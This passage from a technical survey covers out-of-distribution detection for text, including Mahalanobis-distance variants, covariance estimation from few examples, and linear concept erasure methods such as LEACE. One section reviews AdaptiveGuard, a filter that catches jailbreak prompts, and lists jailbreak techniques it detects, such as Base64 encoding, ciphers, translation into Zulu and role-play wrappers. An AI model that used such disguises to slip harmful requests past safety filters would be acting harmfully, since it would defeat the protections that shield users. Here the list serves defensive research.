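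*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman et al., 2025) uses a mixture model that always leaves some probability that a new input belongs to an unseen cluster. The model assumes that the centres of new clusters come from the same distribution as the centres of the known ones. When the classes share one covariance, lie well apart and have many examples each, the relative distance closely tracks the log-odds that the input comes from a new cluster. A new section of the same newspaper might fit the model's assumption, since it probably differs from politics and sport in some of the ways that they differ from each other. An article from another publisher, or in another format, fits less well because it differs from the known classes in ways that they don't differ from each other.

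### Results on text, images and DNA

Ren and colleagues use a simulation in 1,024 dimensions to explain the weakness of the class-conditional distance. Two classes have means at −1 and +1 in the first dimension and are identical in the other 1,023. The standard deviation is 0.25 in every dimension, and the novel points lie at −3 and +3 in the first. Those points are 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds about 64 to their squared distance. But the other 1,023 dimensions add about 1,023 to every point's score, give or take about 45, and this random variation hides much of the difference. The AUROC was 0.831 for the class-conditional distance and 1.0 for the relative distance, which cancels the 1,023 shared dimensions. All of the novelty in the simulation is in the one dimension that separates the known classes, which is the best possible case for the relative distance.

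Their only text benchmark is CLINC150, with BERT as the encoder. They also tested on images, with one CIFAR collection of small photographs as ID data and the other as OOD data, and on DNA sequences from known and unknown bacteria. The table gives AUROCs.

| Data | Encoder | Class-conditional | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (CLINC150) | BERT, pre-trained | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| Text (CLINC150) | BERT, fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.976 |
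| Images (CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10) | Vision Transformer, pre-trained | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| Images (CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10) | Vision Transformer, fine-tuned | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| DNA | BERT-style model, pre-trained | 0.485 | 0.604 |
| DNA | BERT-style model, fine-tuned | 0.559 | 0.720 |

On text, the relative distance recovered most of the benefit of fine-tuning without changing the encoder, though it still needed intent labels to compute a mean for each intent. The advantage disappeared after BERT was fine-tuned for three epochs. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes the shared features that had obscured the useful ones, leaving little for the subtraction to remove. The fine-tuned image model shows the same pattern, but the DNA model does not.

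In the DNA experiments, the relative distance was also more stable during training. As a small convolutional network trained, the AUROC of its class-conditional distance peaked at about 0.66 and then fell to 0.531, even though classification accuracy kept rising. The AUROC of the relative distance rose with accuracy and then levelled off. A developer with no OOD examples can't tell when the class-conditional distance peaks, so a score that improves with classification accuracy is easier to use. We don't know whether text encoders behave the same way.

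Ren and colleagues report results for distance to the whole training set only for images, where distance to each class worked better. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the AUROC was 0.529 for distance to the whole training set, 0.749 for distance to each class and 0.810 for the relative distance. With CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.838, 0.885 and 0.897.

Podolskiy and colleagues compared the class-conditional and class-agnostic distances on the same fine-tuned text embeddings and found little difference. Both did far better than plain Euclidean distance, which ignores the spread of the training data. The class-agnostic distance also lost less accuracy when the researchers used less CLINC150 training data.

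The class means may have mattered so little because the two distances contain almost the same evidence. Algebraically, they treat v identically and differ only along the class directions. In fine-tuned RoBERTa, the unknown requests stood out mainly in low-variance directions beyond the first 150 principal components, which are roughly the directions outside the span of the 150 class means.

The relative distance lost only 0.003 on fine-tuned BERT, although by this reasoning it should do badly on a fine-tuned encoder, because it subtracts that evidence. A tentative explanation is that unknown requests also fall in unusual places along the directions that separate the intents, perhaps in the gaps between class clusters. The two studies used different encoders, and no study seems to have compared all three distances on the same text embeddings.

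### When the known classes overlap

Class means help little if they nearly coincide. If the two means in the example are moved to (0.3, 0) and (−0.3, 0), the total variance on the meaning axis is only 1.09. A new class at (0, 0) then has squared distances of 0.09, 0 and 0.09. The average class-conditional distance of the known texts is close to 2, so none of the three scores can detect the new class.

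Pre-trained RoBERTa comes close to this situation on news, where the class-conditional distance detected held-out topics with an AUROC of only 0.550. On CLINC150 with frozen BERT, Barkley and colleagues obtained 0.791 using a single mean, and Ren and colleagues obtained 0.755 using class means. Their set-ups differ, so we can conclude little from the gap, but class means evidently did not bring a large gain there.

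The relative distance's score of 0.920 shows that the pre-trained embeddings still contained useful information about the intents. Clusters that overlap when all directions are used can be well separated along a few of them, and the relative distance keeps only those few. It might also fix the detection of held-out news topics. But 150 intents leave up to 149 directions, while a news classifier with a handful of classes leaves very few, so the CLINC150 result may not hold for news.

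Unknown texts are harder to detect when there are many classes, because they are more likely to lie near one of the class means. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, trained detectors on subsets of CLINC150. Going from 3 to 20 intents reduced the distance from an unknown request to the nearest intent mean by 20%, and detection became less accurate.

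### How a single mean can rank texts backwards

Summarizers and translation systems have no classes, so their detectors must use a single mean or a substitute. *Rainproof* (2022) points out that using a single mean assumes the training embeddings form one cluster, but translation models' embeddings form several. A novel text between the clusters can then be close to the overall mean, like the new class at (0, 0).

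Distance to a single mean separates BBC training articles well from chat dialogues and forum posts, but poorly from CNN and Daily Mail articles, for which Hofmann and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 92.2%.

A single mean can even make novel texts look more familiar than ordinary ones. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, separates two contributions to a group's average squared distance. For a group with mean ν and covariance C, measured from a reference mean μ with scaling matrix P (in essence the inverse of the reference covariance), the average is

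$$(\nu-\mu)^\top P(\nu-\mu) + \text{tr}(PC)$$

The first term measures how far the group's centre is from the reference mean, and the second measures how spread out the group is. In the example, the known texts have a centre term of 0 and a spread term of 2. If the new class at (0, 0) has a variance of 1 on both axes, its centre term is also 0, but its spread term is 1/10 + 1 = 1.1. The class-agnostic detector would therefore, on average, rate the new class as more familiar than the known classes.

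Saghir found cases where distance tended to rank novel texts as less unusual than ordinary ones, even though the novel group's centre was farther from the reference mean. Saghir described each text with nine numbers that summarize how the internal representations of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, change from layer to layer. The reference set was ordinary texts, and the groups were matched for length. On held-out hate speech, distance from the reference mean had an AUROC of 0.444, below chance, while a linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine features. On ironic tweets, distance scored 0.435 and a classifier scored 0.614. In both cases, the novel texts clustered more tightly than the ordinary ones, which outweighed the greater distance of their centre.

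To test the role of spread, Saghir moved the hate-speech points outward from their centre until their spread matched that of the ordinary texts, which raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545. Spam messages had been more spread out than ordinary messages, and this had helped detection, so matching the spread lowered their AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. Ten earlier evaluations with the same features gave five results above chance and five inconclusive ones, so reversal is not the general rule.

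These features are not ordinary text embeddings, and the study did not test class means. But the formula holds for any fixed reference point, so a tight group of novel texts could also score too low when the detector measures distance from a class mean.

### Estimating the covariance from few examples

All three distances need the inverse of a covariance matrix. For RoBERTa-base this matrix has 768 rows and columns, and n training texts can vary in at most n − 1 directions. With fewer than 769 texts, the matrix has no inverse. Developers then usually compute a pseudoinverse, which gives zero weight to every direction in which the training texts don't vary.

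Talur and colleagues isolated this problem on the ROSTD requests. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on only five requests from each of 12 intents. When they estimated the covariance from the same 60 requests, AUROC was 0.850 and FPR95 was 75.4%. Estimating it from about 30,000 requests, with the same encoder, raised AUROC to 0.989 and lowered FPR95 to 4.9%. So 60 requests were enough to train a useful encoder but too few to estimate its covariance. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 requests. The pseudoinverse may do so much damage because it ignores many of the low-variance directions in which novel text tends to stand out after fine-tuning.

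A developer with only 60 examples can't collect 30,000 for the covariance, so Talur and colleagues correct the estimate instead. Their best correction overall is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a simple one that has the same variance in every direction:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrink}} = (1-\alpha)\Sigma + \alpha \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}{d} I$$

Here d is the number of dimensions, and they set α to 0.1. Suppose that in the two-axis example a few training texts have almost the same style, so the estimated variance is 1 for meaning but 0.01 for style. Without shrinkage, one unit of deviation in style would add 100 to the squared distance. The average variance is 0.505, so shrinkage raises the style variance to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.505 = 0.0595, and the same deviation adds about 17 to the squared distance.

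The table shows mean AUROCs over 20 repetitions with five training requests per intent. The energy score measures novelty using only the classifier's outputs, without a covariance.

| Dataset | Training requests | Usual covariance | Shrinkage | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 15 | 0.714 | 0.949 | 0.934 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 0.766 | 0.902 | 0.889 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 0.851 | 0.944 | 0.939 |
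| CLINC150 | 750 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.950 |

Shrinkage matters most when there are few examples. With ten requests per intent, CLINC150 provides 1,500 texts, and shrinkage made no difference. The advantages over the energy score are less convincing, since each is smaller than the variation between repetitions. Keeping only the variance of each dimension and discarding all correlations worked almost as well as shrinkage.

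The covariance formula in Talur and colleagues' paper subtracts the overall mean, not the class means. If their experiments did the same, their detector measures distance from the class means but scales it by the total spread. In the two-axis example, the new class at (0, 0) would then have a squared distance of 9/10 = 0.9 instead of 9, below the average of about 1.1 for known texts. To catch new classes that lie between known ones, a developer therefore has to use the class means to compute the covariance as well as to measure distance.

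### Changes to the embeddings and directions

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examines why the class-conditional distance works well with some image models and badly with others. One model with 87.1% classification accuracy accepted 58.2% of the OOD images in the NINCO test set, while a less accurate model (84.5%) accepted only 31.3%.

They traced the difference to the length of the embedding vectors. If each class followed a Gaussian with the shared covariance, vector lengths within a class would vary little. In the weaker detector they varied a lot, both within and between classes, and images with short vectors got low novelty scores whether they were familiar or not. The remedy is to scale every embedding to length 1 before computing the means and the covariance:

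$$\tilde z = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

For the weaker model, this roughly halved a measure of how much the class variances differ from the shared variance, from 0.26 to 0.12. Müller and Hein tested 44 models using ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) as ID data, and report consistent improvements in detection. They did not test text.

Normalizing the vectors is unlikely to stop a text detector from reacting to the number of words. Liu and Shu found that text length affects cosine similarity, which already ignores vector magnitude. Text length must therefore affect the direction of an embedding, which normalization doesn't change.

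Full normalization is not always best, even for images. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) adjusts vector lengths by a variable amount chosen from ID data alone, and this beat fixed normalization in most settings. Results also depended strongly on the encoder. Assuming that all classes share one covariance matrix may also cause problems. Linderman and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that they differ by more than chance would produce. They propose estimating a separate matrix for each class while sharing information between classes, which makes the estimates for small classes more reliable.

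*ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) adapts a pre-trained image encoder to a new task without training it. It computes the class means and within-class covariance from the new task's training images, then drops the directions with the least variance, because dividing by a variance near zero magnifies noise. A fixed rule decides whether to keep 95% or 99% of the total variance, so the developer doesn't need to tune anything or supply OOD examples.

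The experiments used three encoders on photographs and on microscope images of cells. With ImageNet as ID data, AUROC rose over the ordinary class-conditional distance by 0.02 to 0.03 on similar OOD images and by 0.05 to 0.08 on more distant ones. On the other three datasets, AUROC mostly changed by about 0.01 or less.

This method could make detection worse on text, because the directions it drops resemble those in which Podolskiy and colleagues found that unknown requests stood out. Ren and colleagues found the opposite on images, where the high-variance directions separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 and the rest added mostly noise. The difference may lie in the type of data or in how the researchers trained the encoders. Until someone tests *ReMaD* on text, its results don't show which directions a text detector can safely discard.

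*MahaVar* (2026) keeps the distance to the nearest class and adds a term for how much the distances vary across classes. A familiar image tends to be close to one class and far from the rest, while a novel image's distances are more even. In the two-axis example, the new class is at a squared distance of 9 from both means, whereas the typical known text is at 0 and 36. The far-domain text at (3, 10) is at 100 and 136, which is the same gap of 36, so style cancels out of the added term as it does from the relative distance. But the score still includes the nearest-class distance, so the far-domain text still looks novel. The experiments again cover only images.

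### Using class means to detect jailbreak prompts

In some applications, the detector should flag unfamiliar forms. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, built a filter for prompts to a language model to catch new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will answer it. For the filter, they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. They then computed a mean for each class and one shared covariance, and flagged any prompt whose distance to the nearer mean exceeded that of 99% of the training prompts.

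The test used 1,050 unsafe prompts rewritten with ten known jailbreak techniques, such as encoding the text in Base64 or a simple cipher, translating it into Zulu, hiding it in program code or wrapping it in a role-play. The filter caught 95.5% of the rewritten prompts, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. The flagged prompts then served as training examples for small updates to the classifier.

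These jailbreaks correspond to the text at (3, 4) in the two-axis example because they keep the harmful meaning and change only the form. The class-conditional distance suits this task. The relative distance would be a poor choice because, with only two classes, it would use only the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts and would cancel most of the evidence of an unusual form.

The result probably overstates how well class means alone would work. Yang and colleagues also trained the classifier on 17,176 other jailbreak prompts, with an extra loss that pushed their scores away from those of ordinary prompts. The ordinary training prompts were all under 100 characters, and a role-play or a block of code is usually much longer, so the filter may be reacting partly to length. The test also contained no harmless prompts in an unusual form, so it doesn't show how often the filter would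 flag an innocent question in Zulu or an ordinary request for help with code.

Harmful prompts in ordinary language are harder to detect with this kind of distance. *Trust The Typical* applied the Mahalanobis distance directly to text embeddings on safety benchmarks and got AUROCs between 0.22 and 0.73, several of them far below chance. A nearest-neighbour score reached about 0.80 to 0.84 on the toxicity benchmarks, but its false positive rate at the usual threshold was still typically above 80%.

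## Can the directions that carry domain and style be removed?

The relative distance in effect discards every direction that doesn't separate the known classes. A developer who knows which property the detector should ignore, such as a text's source, can instead label some texts with that property, find the directions that carry it, and remove only those from the embeddings. This method, called linear concept erasure, doesn't change the encoder, so it takes far less compute than retraining the encoder on pairs that suppress style.

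Erasure makes it much easier to match texts on the same topic across sources and languages. But no study seems to have tested it on a text novelty detector, so its effect on detecting new meaning is unknown. The geometry suggests that erasure can help when all the sources cover the same topics, but can do harm when they don't.

### Removing one direction at a time

Let u be a vector of length 1 pointing in the unwanted direction. Orthogonal projection subtracts from each embedding x its component along u:

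$$x' = x - (u^\top x)\,u = (I - uu^\top)\,x$$

With u = (0.6, 0.8), the embedding (3, 0) has a component of 1.8 along u, and the projection moves it to (1.92, −1.44).

Finding u is the hard part. Early work used principal component analysis to find a gender direction in word vectors, but removing it left some of the gender information behind (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022, *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*). Iterative null-space projection (INLP) therefore works in rounds. It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects out the classifier's weight vector, and trains a new classifier on what is left. It stops when a new classifier does no better than guessing, or after a fixed number of rounds.

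INLP can remove more than necessary. In a small example adapted from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), a text's first coordinate is 1 for politics and −1 for sport. Its second coordinate is the first plus 1 if the text is from a blog, and the first minus 1 if it is from a newspaper.

| | Newspaper | Blog |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Sport | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) |

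The best linear predictor of the source is the second coordinate minus the first, so INLP starts by removing the direction (−1, 1). This leaves only the sum of the two coordinates, which still averages 1 for blogs and −1 for newspapers. INLP therefore runs a second round and removes the last remaining dimension, along with the topic information. Dropping the second coordinate would have been enough to remove the source information, because the first doesn't depend on the source.

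Ravfogel and colleagues prove that for linear regression on a single attribute, it is enough to remove one direction, the covariance between the embeddings and the attribute. (In the example, this is the second coordinate.) For classification they found no such formula, so their method, R-LACE, searches for the projection P:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P}\ \sum_n \ell\left(y_n,\ \theta^\top P x_n\right)$$

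Here θ is the weights of a linear classifier, y is the attribute, ℓ is the classifier's loss, and P is a projection that removes a chosen number of dimensions. R-LACE alternates between updating the classifier to lower the loss and updating the projection to raise it.

### LEACE

Belrose and colleagues replaced the search with a formula. They first proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the average embedding is the same for every value of the attribute. A linear function's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average embedding, so if the groups have the same average embedding, the function's average output is the same for all of them. The average embeddings are equal if and only if every dimension of the embedding has zero covariance with the attribute labels.

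Many projections meet this condition. LEACE is the one that changes the embeddings least. For centred embeddings X and attribute labels Z, it solves

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert PX - X\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(PX, Z) = 0$$

The solution is

$$P^* = I - W^{+}(W\Sigma_{XZ})(W\Sigma_{XZ})^{+}\,W, \qquad W = (\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$$

and the erased embedding is

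$$x' = \mu + P^*(x - \mu)$$

Here μ is the mean embedding, Σ_XX is the covariance of the embeddings, Σ_XZ is their covariance with the labels, and the plus sign marks a pseudoinverse. W rescales the space so that every direction has equal variance. The middle factor picks out the part that correlates with the labels, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result. Erasing an attribute with k values removes at most k − 1 dimensions.

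In the four-text example, orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to zero, whereas LEACE sets it equal to the first, which is the best available guess of its value without information about the source. The mean squared change is 2 for orthogonal projection and 1 for LEACE.

LEACE removed one dimension from BERT embeddings of short biographies, after which a linear classifier could predict gender no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than chance.

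LEACE's guarantee applies only to linear classifiers, the labelled attribute, and texts distributed like those used to fit the eraser. If the labels separate newspapers from blogs, LEACE removes information about length or formality only where these differ on average between the two.

### What erasure does for topic similarity

The best evidence on text comes from Fan and colleagues, who applied LEACE to ten embedding models with 23 million to 560 million parameters. In one set of tests, they grouped newspaper articles, summaries of congressional bills and executive orders into 21 clusters, matching the number of policy topics in the data, and measured purity, the share of texts that belong to their cluster's most common topic. In another set, they searched for each document's counterpart in a different source or language and measured recall@1, the share of documents whose nearest neighbour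 is that counterpart. The table shows results before and after erasure for E5-base, a multilingual model, and MiniLM, a small model without multilingual training.

| Test | Erased attribute | E5-base | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering bills and newspaper articles (purity) | Source | 0.240 → 0.375 | 0.346 → 0.507 |
| Matching US Supreme Court summaries from Oyez and Wikipedia (Recall@1) | Source | 0.371 → 0.737 | 0.623 → 0.747 |
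| Matching German and French summaries of Swiss court cases (Recall@1) | Language | 0.178 → 0.748 | 0.008 → 0.030 |

Purity rose for all ten models in every combination of sources. The increase was 0.13 to 0.17 for bills and newspapers, but as little as 0.001 for one model on orders and newspapers. E5-base evidently represented the content of the German and French cases in a similar way, but the much larger difference between the languages obscured this similarity until it was erased. MiniLM evidently represented little of the content similarly in the two languages, so erasure had little to uncover.

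Erasure helped most where one direction dominated the embeddings. Across the matching tests, the relative gain in Recall@1 correlated at 0.79 with the share of variance along the first principal component. For the German and French summaries, this component separated the two languages almost perfectly.

A detector would probably gain somewhat less, because the researchers fitted each eraser on the same texts they then searched. A detector has to erase the source from texts that arrive after the eraser is fitted.

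Fan and colleagues also tested whether erasers fitted on the policy or court texts hurt performance when applied to embeddings from unrelated search and similarity benchmarks. Performance barely changed. On a search task about corporate lobbying, for example, MiniLM scored 0.864 before erasure with the policy eraser and 0.865 after it. These "out-of-distribution" tests suggest that erasure has few side effects, but they don't measure novelty detection. An eraser that hardly affects performance on unfamiliar texts may also do little about whatever makes their style unfamiliar.

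The method needs a source or language label for every text used to fit the eraser. Fan and colleagues tried generating labels automatically, but this had no measurable benefit. They also tried removing the first principal component, which needs no labels. On the Supreme Court summaries, this worked as well as LEACE for the E5 models but much less well for most of the others, and in a few cases it was worse than doing nothing. On the lobbying task, removing the component cut MiniLM's score from 0.864 to 0.012. Such a large drop is strange when only one of 384 dimensions is lost. The researchers don't explain it, and I would not rule out an error in the procedure.

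Erasure that uses labels doesn't always help either. When English news articles came from dozens of outlets with a handful of articles each, erasing the outlet didn't improve matching. On 28 tasks that match translated sentences, erasing the language changed more than half of the scores by less than 0.01. Fan and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Huang and others that erased language before multilingual search and got mixed results. They suggest that erasure may work less well on short queries than on pairs of full documents, or that models have little left to gain on benchmarks close to their training data.

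### Putting an eraser in front of a novelty score

None of this work computes a novelty score, but the steps for doing so follow from the formulas:

1. Collect texts from several sources, label each with its source, embed them and fit the eraser.
2. Apply the eraser to the ID training embeddings and recompute the class means and the covariance.
3. Invert the covariance with a pseudoinverse, since the erased embeddings no longer vary in every direction.
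4. Apply the same eraser to the ID validation texts, to set a new threshold, and then to each incoming text before scoring it.

An incoming text needs no source label. The pseudoinverse needs a sensible cut-off because rounding errors can leave an erased direction with a tiny variance instead of zero. Dividing by that variance would bring the direction back as noise with an enormous weight.

The first step is the hardest in practice. If all the ID data comes from one newspaper, the source label is constant and has no covariance with the embeddings. LEACE's constraint therefore already holds, and it returns the embeddings unchanged. The developer has to add texts from other sources, and the choice of those texts determines what the eraser removes. An eraser fitted on newspapers and blogs makes their average embeddings equal, but a forum post may differ from both in another direction, and the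 detector will still react to that difference.

Even for the sources in the fitting data, the guarantee doesn't extend to the novelty score, because the squared Mahalanobis distance is a quadratic function of the embedding, not a linear one. Suppose that after erasure newspaper articles and blog posts have the same mean, but in one direction the articles have a variance of 1 and the posts a variance of 4. No linear classifier can use that direction to tell them apart. But in a detector trained on the newspaper, that direction adds an average of 1 to the squared distance of an article and 4 to that of a post, so the detector will still flag too many posts.

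### When style and topic overlap

Erasure can also remove meaning. In the earlier two-axis example, a newspaper's politics and sport articles have means at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), with a variance of 1 on each axis, and a new class is centred at (0, 0). This time the data also include a blog on the same two topics, whose posts lie 4.8 units further along the style axis.

The developer fits the eraser on equal numbers of texts from each source, but politics makes up 20% of the newspaper articles and 80% of the blog posts. The average article is therefore at 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.8 on the meaning axis, and the average post is at +1.8. The source means differ by (3.6, 4.8) = 6 × (0.6, 0.8), so the eraser removes the direction (0.6, 0.8), which mixes topic with style.

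Each newspaper class mean has a component of magnitude 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 along that direction. Orthogonal projection therefore cuts the squared distance from the new class's centre to the nearest class mean from 9 to 9 − 1.8² = 5.76. The variance within each class is still 1 along the remaining line, so 5.76 is also the squared Mahalanobis distance. The table compares this projection with no erasure and with removing style alone. Its figures are for Gaussian classes, with a variance of 1 on each axis for the new class too.

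| | No erasure | Remove (0.6, 0.8) | Remove (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, centre of new class | 9 | 5.76 | 9 |
| Threshold that accepts 95% of ID texts | about 6.0 | about 3.8 | about 3.8 |
| New-class texts accepted | about 46% | about 65% | about 30% |
| Squared distance, average blog post on politics | 23.0 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Squared distance, average blog post on sport | 23.0 | 8.3 | 0 |

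Removing pure style stops blog posts on known topics from looking novel. The detector also misses fewer texts from the new class, because random variation in style no longer adds noise to the score. But removing the mixed direction makes the detector miss more of these texts than it does when nothing is removed.

It doesn't fully deal with style either. The average blog post on sport is still over the threshold, and the average blog post on politics is now closer to the newspaper's sport articles than to its politics articles. The guarantee still holds because the two sources have the same overall mean, but their means within each topic still differ.

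A developer can avoid this by balancing the topics, through sampling or reweighting, before fitting the eraser. The source means would then differ by (0, 4.8), and the eraser would remove only style. Balancing requires topic labels for the blog posts, and it works only for topics the developer knows about. If the newspaper uses more technical vocabulary than the blog, the source direction will include technical vocabulary, and removing that direction may hide the newspaper's first science article.

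LEACE's projection generally differs from the orthogonal one, but any two projections that send the same directions to zero give the same Mahalanobis distance once the developer recomputes the means and the covariance. With the unbalanced sample, LEACE would leave the plain squared distance between the new class's centre and the nearest class mean at about 7.8 instead of 5.76. It would also raise each class's variance along the remaining line to about 1.35, and 7.8 divided by 1.35 is again about 5.76. LEACE's smaller edit therefore brings no advantage with the Mahalanobis score, though it can matter for nearest-neighbour and cosine scores, which don't rescale by the spread.

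The size of the edit matters a great deal when the rest of the system stays fixed. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. Its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, the smaller edit, and to 3.24 with an orthogonal projection that removes the same kind of covariance.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) tackles overlap with a method called SPLICE, which *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) lists as SPLINCE. It adds a second constraint to LEACE, so that the covariance between the embeddings and a task label Y stays the same:

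$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0, \qquad P\,\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY}$$

In tests on biographies and on toxic text in several languages, SPLICE tended to preserve accuracy better than earlier erasers when the task and the erased attribute were strongly correlated. It is less promising for novelty detection. In the two-axis example, any eraser that keeps one dimension must map (0.6, 0.8) to zero, so the squared Mahalanobis distance would again be 5.76. In more dimensions, the second constraint protects only the known classes, because a developer has no labels for the unknown ones.

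### Erasing what nonlinear models can still find

A neural network can often recover an attribute after linear erasure, because the groups' distributions may still differ in spread or shape. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) try to match the whole distributions, not only their means. The stronger version of their method applies an orthogonal form of LEACE, then learns a second projection that minimizes a measure of the difference between the groups' distributions. The developer chooses how many dimensions to keep.

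A small neural network predicted gender from BERT embeddings of biographies with 99.4% accuracy before erasure. With 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions left, its accuracy fell to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% expected from guessing, but accuracy at predicting occupation also fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. This 14.5-point loss is much larger than the two points that Belrose and colleagues lost with linear erasure on similar data.

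A dataset of tweets labeled as African-American English or Standard American English is closer to the problem of style. Keeping 15 dimensions reduced the network's accuracy on the dialect label from 88.0% to 57.2%, while accuracy on sentiment fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. Two earlier nonlinear erasers did better here, with 53.7% on dialect and 73.9% on sentiment. The embeddings came from an encoder fine-tuned on sentiment, which probably made sentiment easier to preserve than a class the encoder wasn't trained on.

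### The closest tests on detection

The nearest test on text used a supervised classifier that tells machine-written text from human text. *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings* (2024) reports that erasing one syntactic property from RoBERTa embeddings raised average accuracy on unfamiliar domains by about 3%, and by 6% when moving from Wikipedia to Reddit. So erasure can make a text classifier less dependent on domain, but this classifier was trained on labelled examples of both kinds of text. A novelty detector has no examples of the texts it needs to catch during training.

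The evidence for anomaly detection that ignores a chosen attribute comes from images. *RED PANDA* (Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen, 2022) labels each normal training image with a nuisance attribute, such as the camera angle, and retrains the encoder to ignore it instead of using linear erasure. A contrastive loss pushes images apart only if they share a camera angle, which encourages the images from every angle to fill the embedding space in the same way. A second network reconstructs each image from its embedding and the camera angle, so that the embedding keeps everything else. The novelty score is the distance to the nearest training image in the embedding space.

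The researchers left some combinations out of the training data, such as a particular car model seen from a particular angle. A good detector should accept these new combinations and flag only new car models. The table shows AUROCs for *RED PANDA* and for the same kind of score on an encoder with no retraining. The ideal in the middle column of results is 0.5, which means that new combinations look no stranger than familiar ones.

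| Images (ignored attribute) | Encoder | Anomalies vs all normal images | New vs familiar combinations | Anomalies vs new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D (camera angle) | Not retrained | 0.946 | 0.564 | 0.916 |
| Cars3D (camera angle) | *RED PANDA* | 0.985 | 0.506 | 0.980 |
| SmallNORB (camera angle) | Not retrained | 0.908 | 0.819 | 0.768 |
| SmallNORB (camera angle) | *RED PANDA* | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.943 |
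| Edges2Shoes (photo or sketch) | Not retrained | 0.500 | 0.631 | 0.455 |
| Edges2Shoes (photo or sketch) | *RED PANDA* | 0.781 | 0.711 | 0.719 |

On the first two datasets, ignoring the camera angle removed most of the false alarms and improved the detection of real anomalies. The shoe images are harder because a photo and a sketch differ much more than two camera angles do. Retraining improved anomaly detection there too, but it also made the detector rate new combinations as more unusual.

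Each value of the ignored attribute also appeared in the training data. The equivalent for text would be giving a detector trained on both newspapers and blogs its first blog post about sport, rather than its first blog post of any kind. Cohen and colleagues expect their method to perform much worse when the groups have little content in common, a problem that also affects linear erasure.

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, applied a linear projection before computing a novelty score. They found that detectors built on a classifier of skin lesions detect stray ink on the skin more easily when it is red, like the lesions, than when it is black. For the Mahalanobis distance, AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink. They argue that changes in ink colour move the embedding along directions in which the training images already vary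 a lot, and that the Mahalanobis distance gives these directions little weight. Projecting them out reduced the gap for several distance-based detectors. However, finding these directions required images containing the artefacts that the detector was supposed to catch, sorted by colour.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also addresses nuisance directions, but with nearly the opposite method. Like *ReMaD*, it keeps only the directions with the most variance in the training data. This needs no labels, but it assumes that nuisances lie in the low-variance directions, and in the ink experiments they lay in the high-variance ones.

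## Can one detector catch both new meaning and unfamiliar domains?

Erasing domain and style makes sense only when the detector should ignore them. Many systems need to flag both new topics from familiar sources and texts from unfamiliar sources. Fine-tuning on class labels makes new topics easier to detect but unfamiliar sources harder. Researchers have therefore tried to limit this damage, to combine the pre-trained and fine-tuned encoders, and to use information from inside the fine-tuned encoder as well as its final output.

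In tests with RoBERTa, a detector that combined the two encoders missed fewer novel texts on average than one that used either alone. Averaging over all the layers of the fine-tuned encoder did about as well with only one encoder. But both encoders place many articles on new topics among the training texts, and no combination of the two can catch those.

### Limiting the damage of fine-tuning

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. On IMDB, this would have prevented much of the damage without making the sentiment classifier less accurate. Uppaal and colleagues reduced the damage further by continuing RoBERTa's masked-word training on the ID texts before one epoch of fine-tuning. Their detector accepted 16.6% of SST-2 reviews with the extra training and 25.4% without it. On news topics, though, the classifier keeps improving well after the first epoch.

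One epoch may still be enough for the detector. With the nearest-neighbour score, the pre-trained encoder accepted 84.5% of articles from the held-out news classes. That share fell to 48.1% after one epoch and was no lower after ten. A developer could use an early version of the encoder for detection and the final version for classification, but would have to run both.

The stopping point is hard to choose without OOD examples. Chen and colleagues selected model versions by their performance on ID validation texts, which did not prevent the damage.

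Linear probing avoids the damage by freezing the encoder and training only the classifier on top. The detector keeps the strengths and weaknesses of the pre-trained features, including poor detection of new topics. The classifier is also less accurate. On 20 Newsgroups, Uppaal and colleagues reached about 61% accuracy after 100 epochs of linear probing, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full training.

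Chen and colleagues tested three methods between these extremes:

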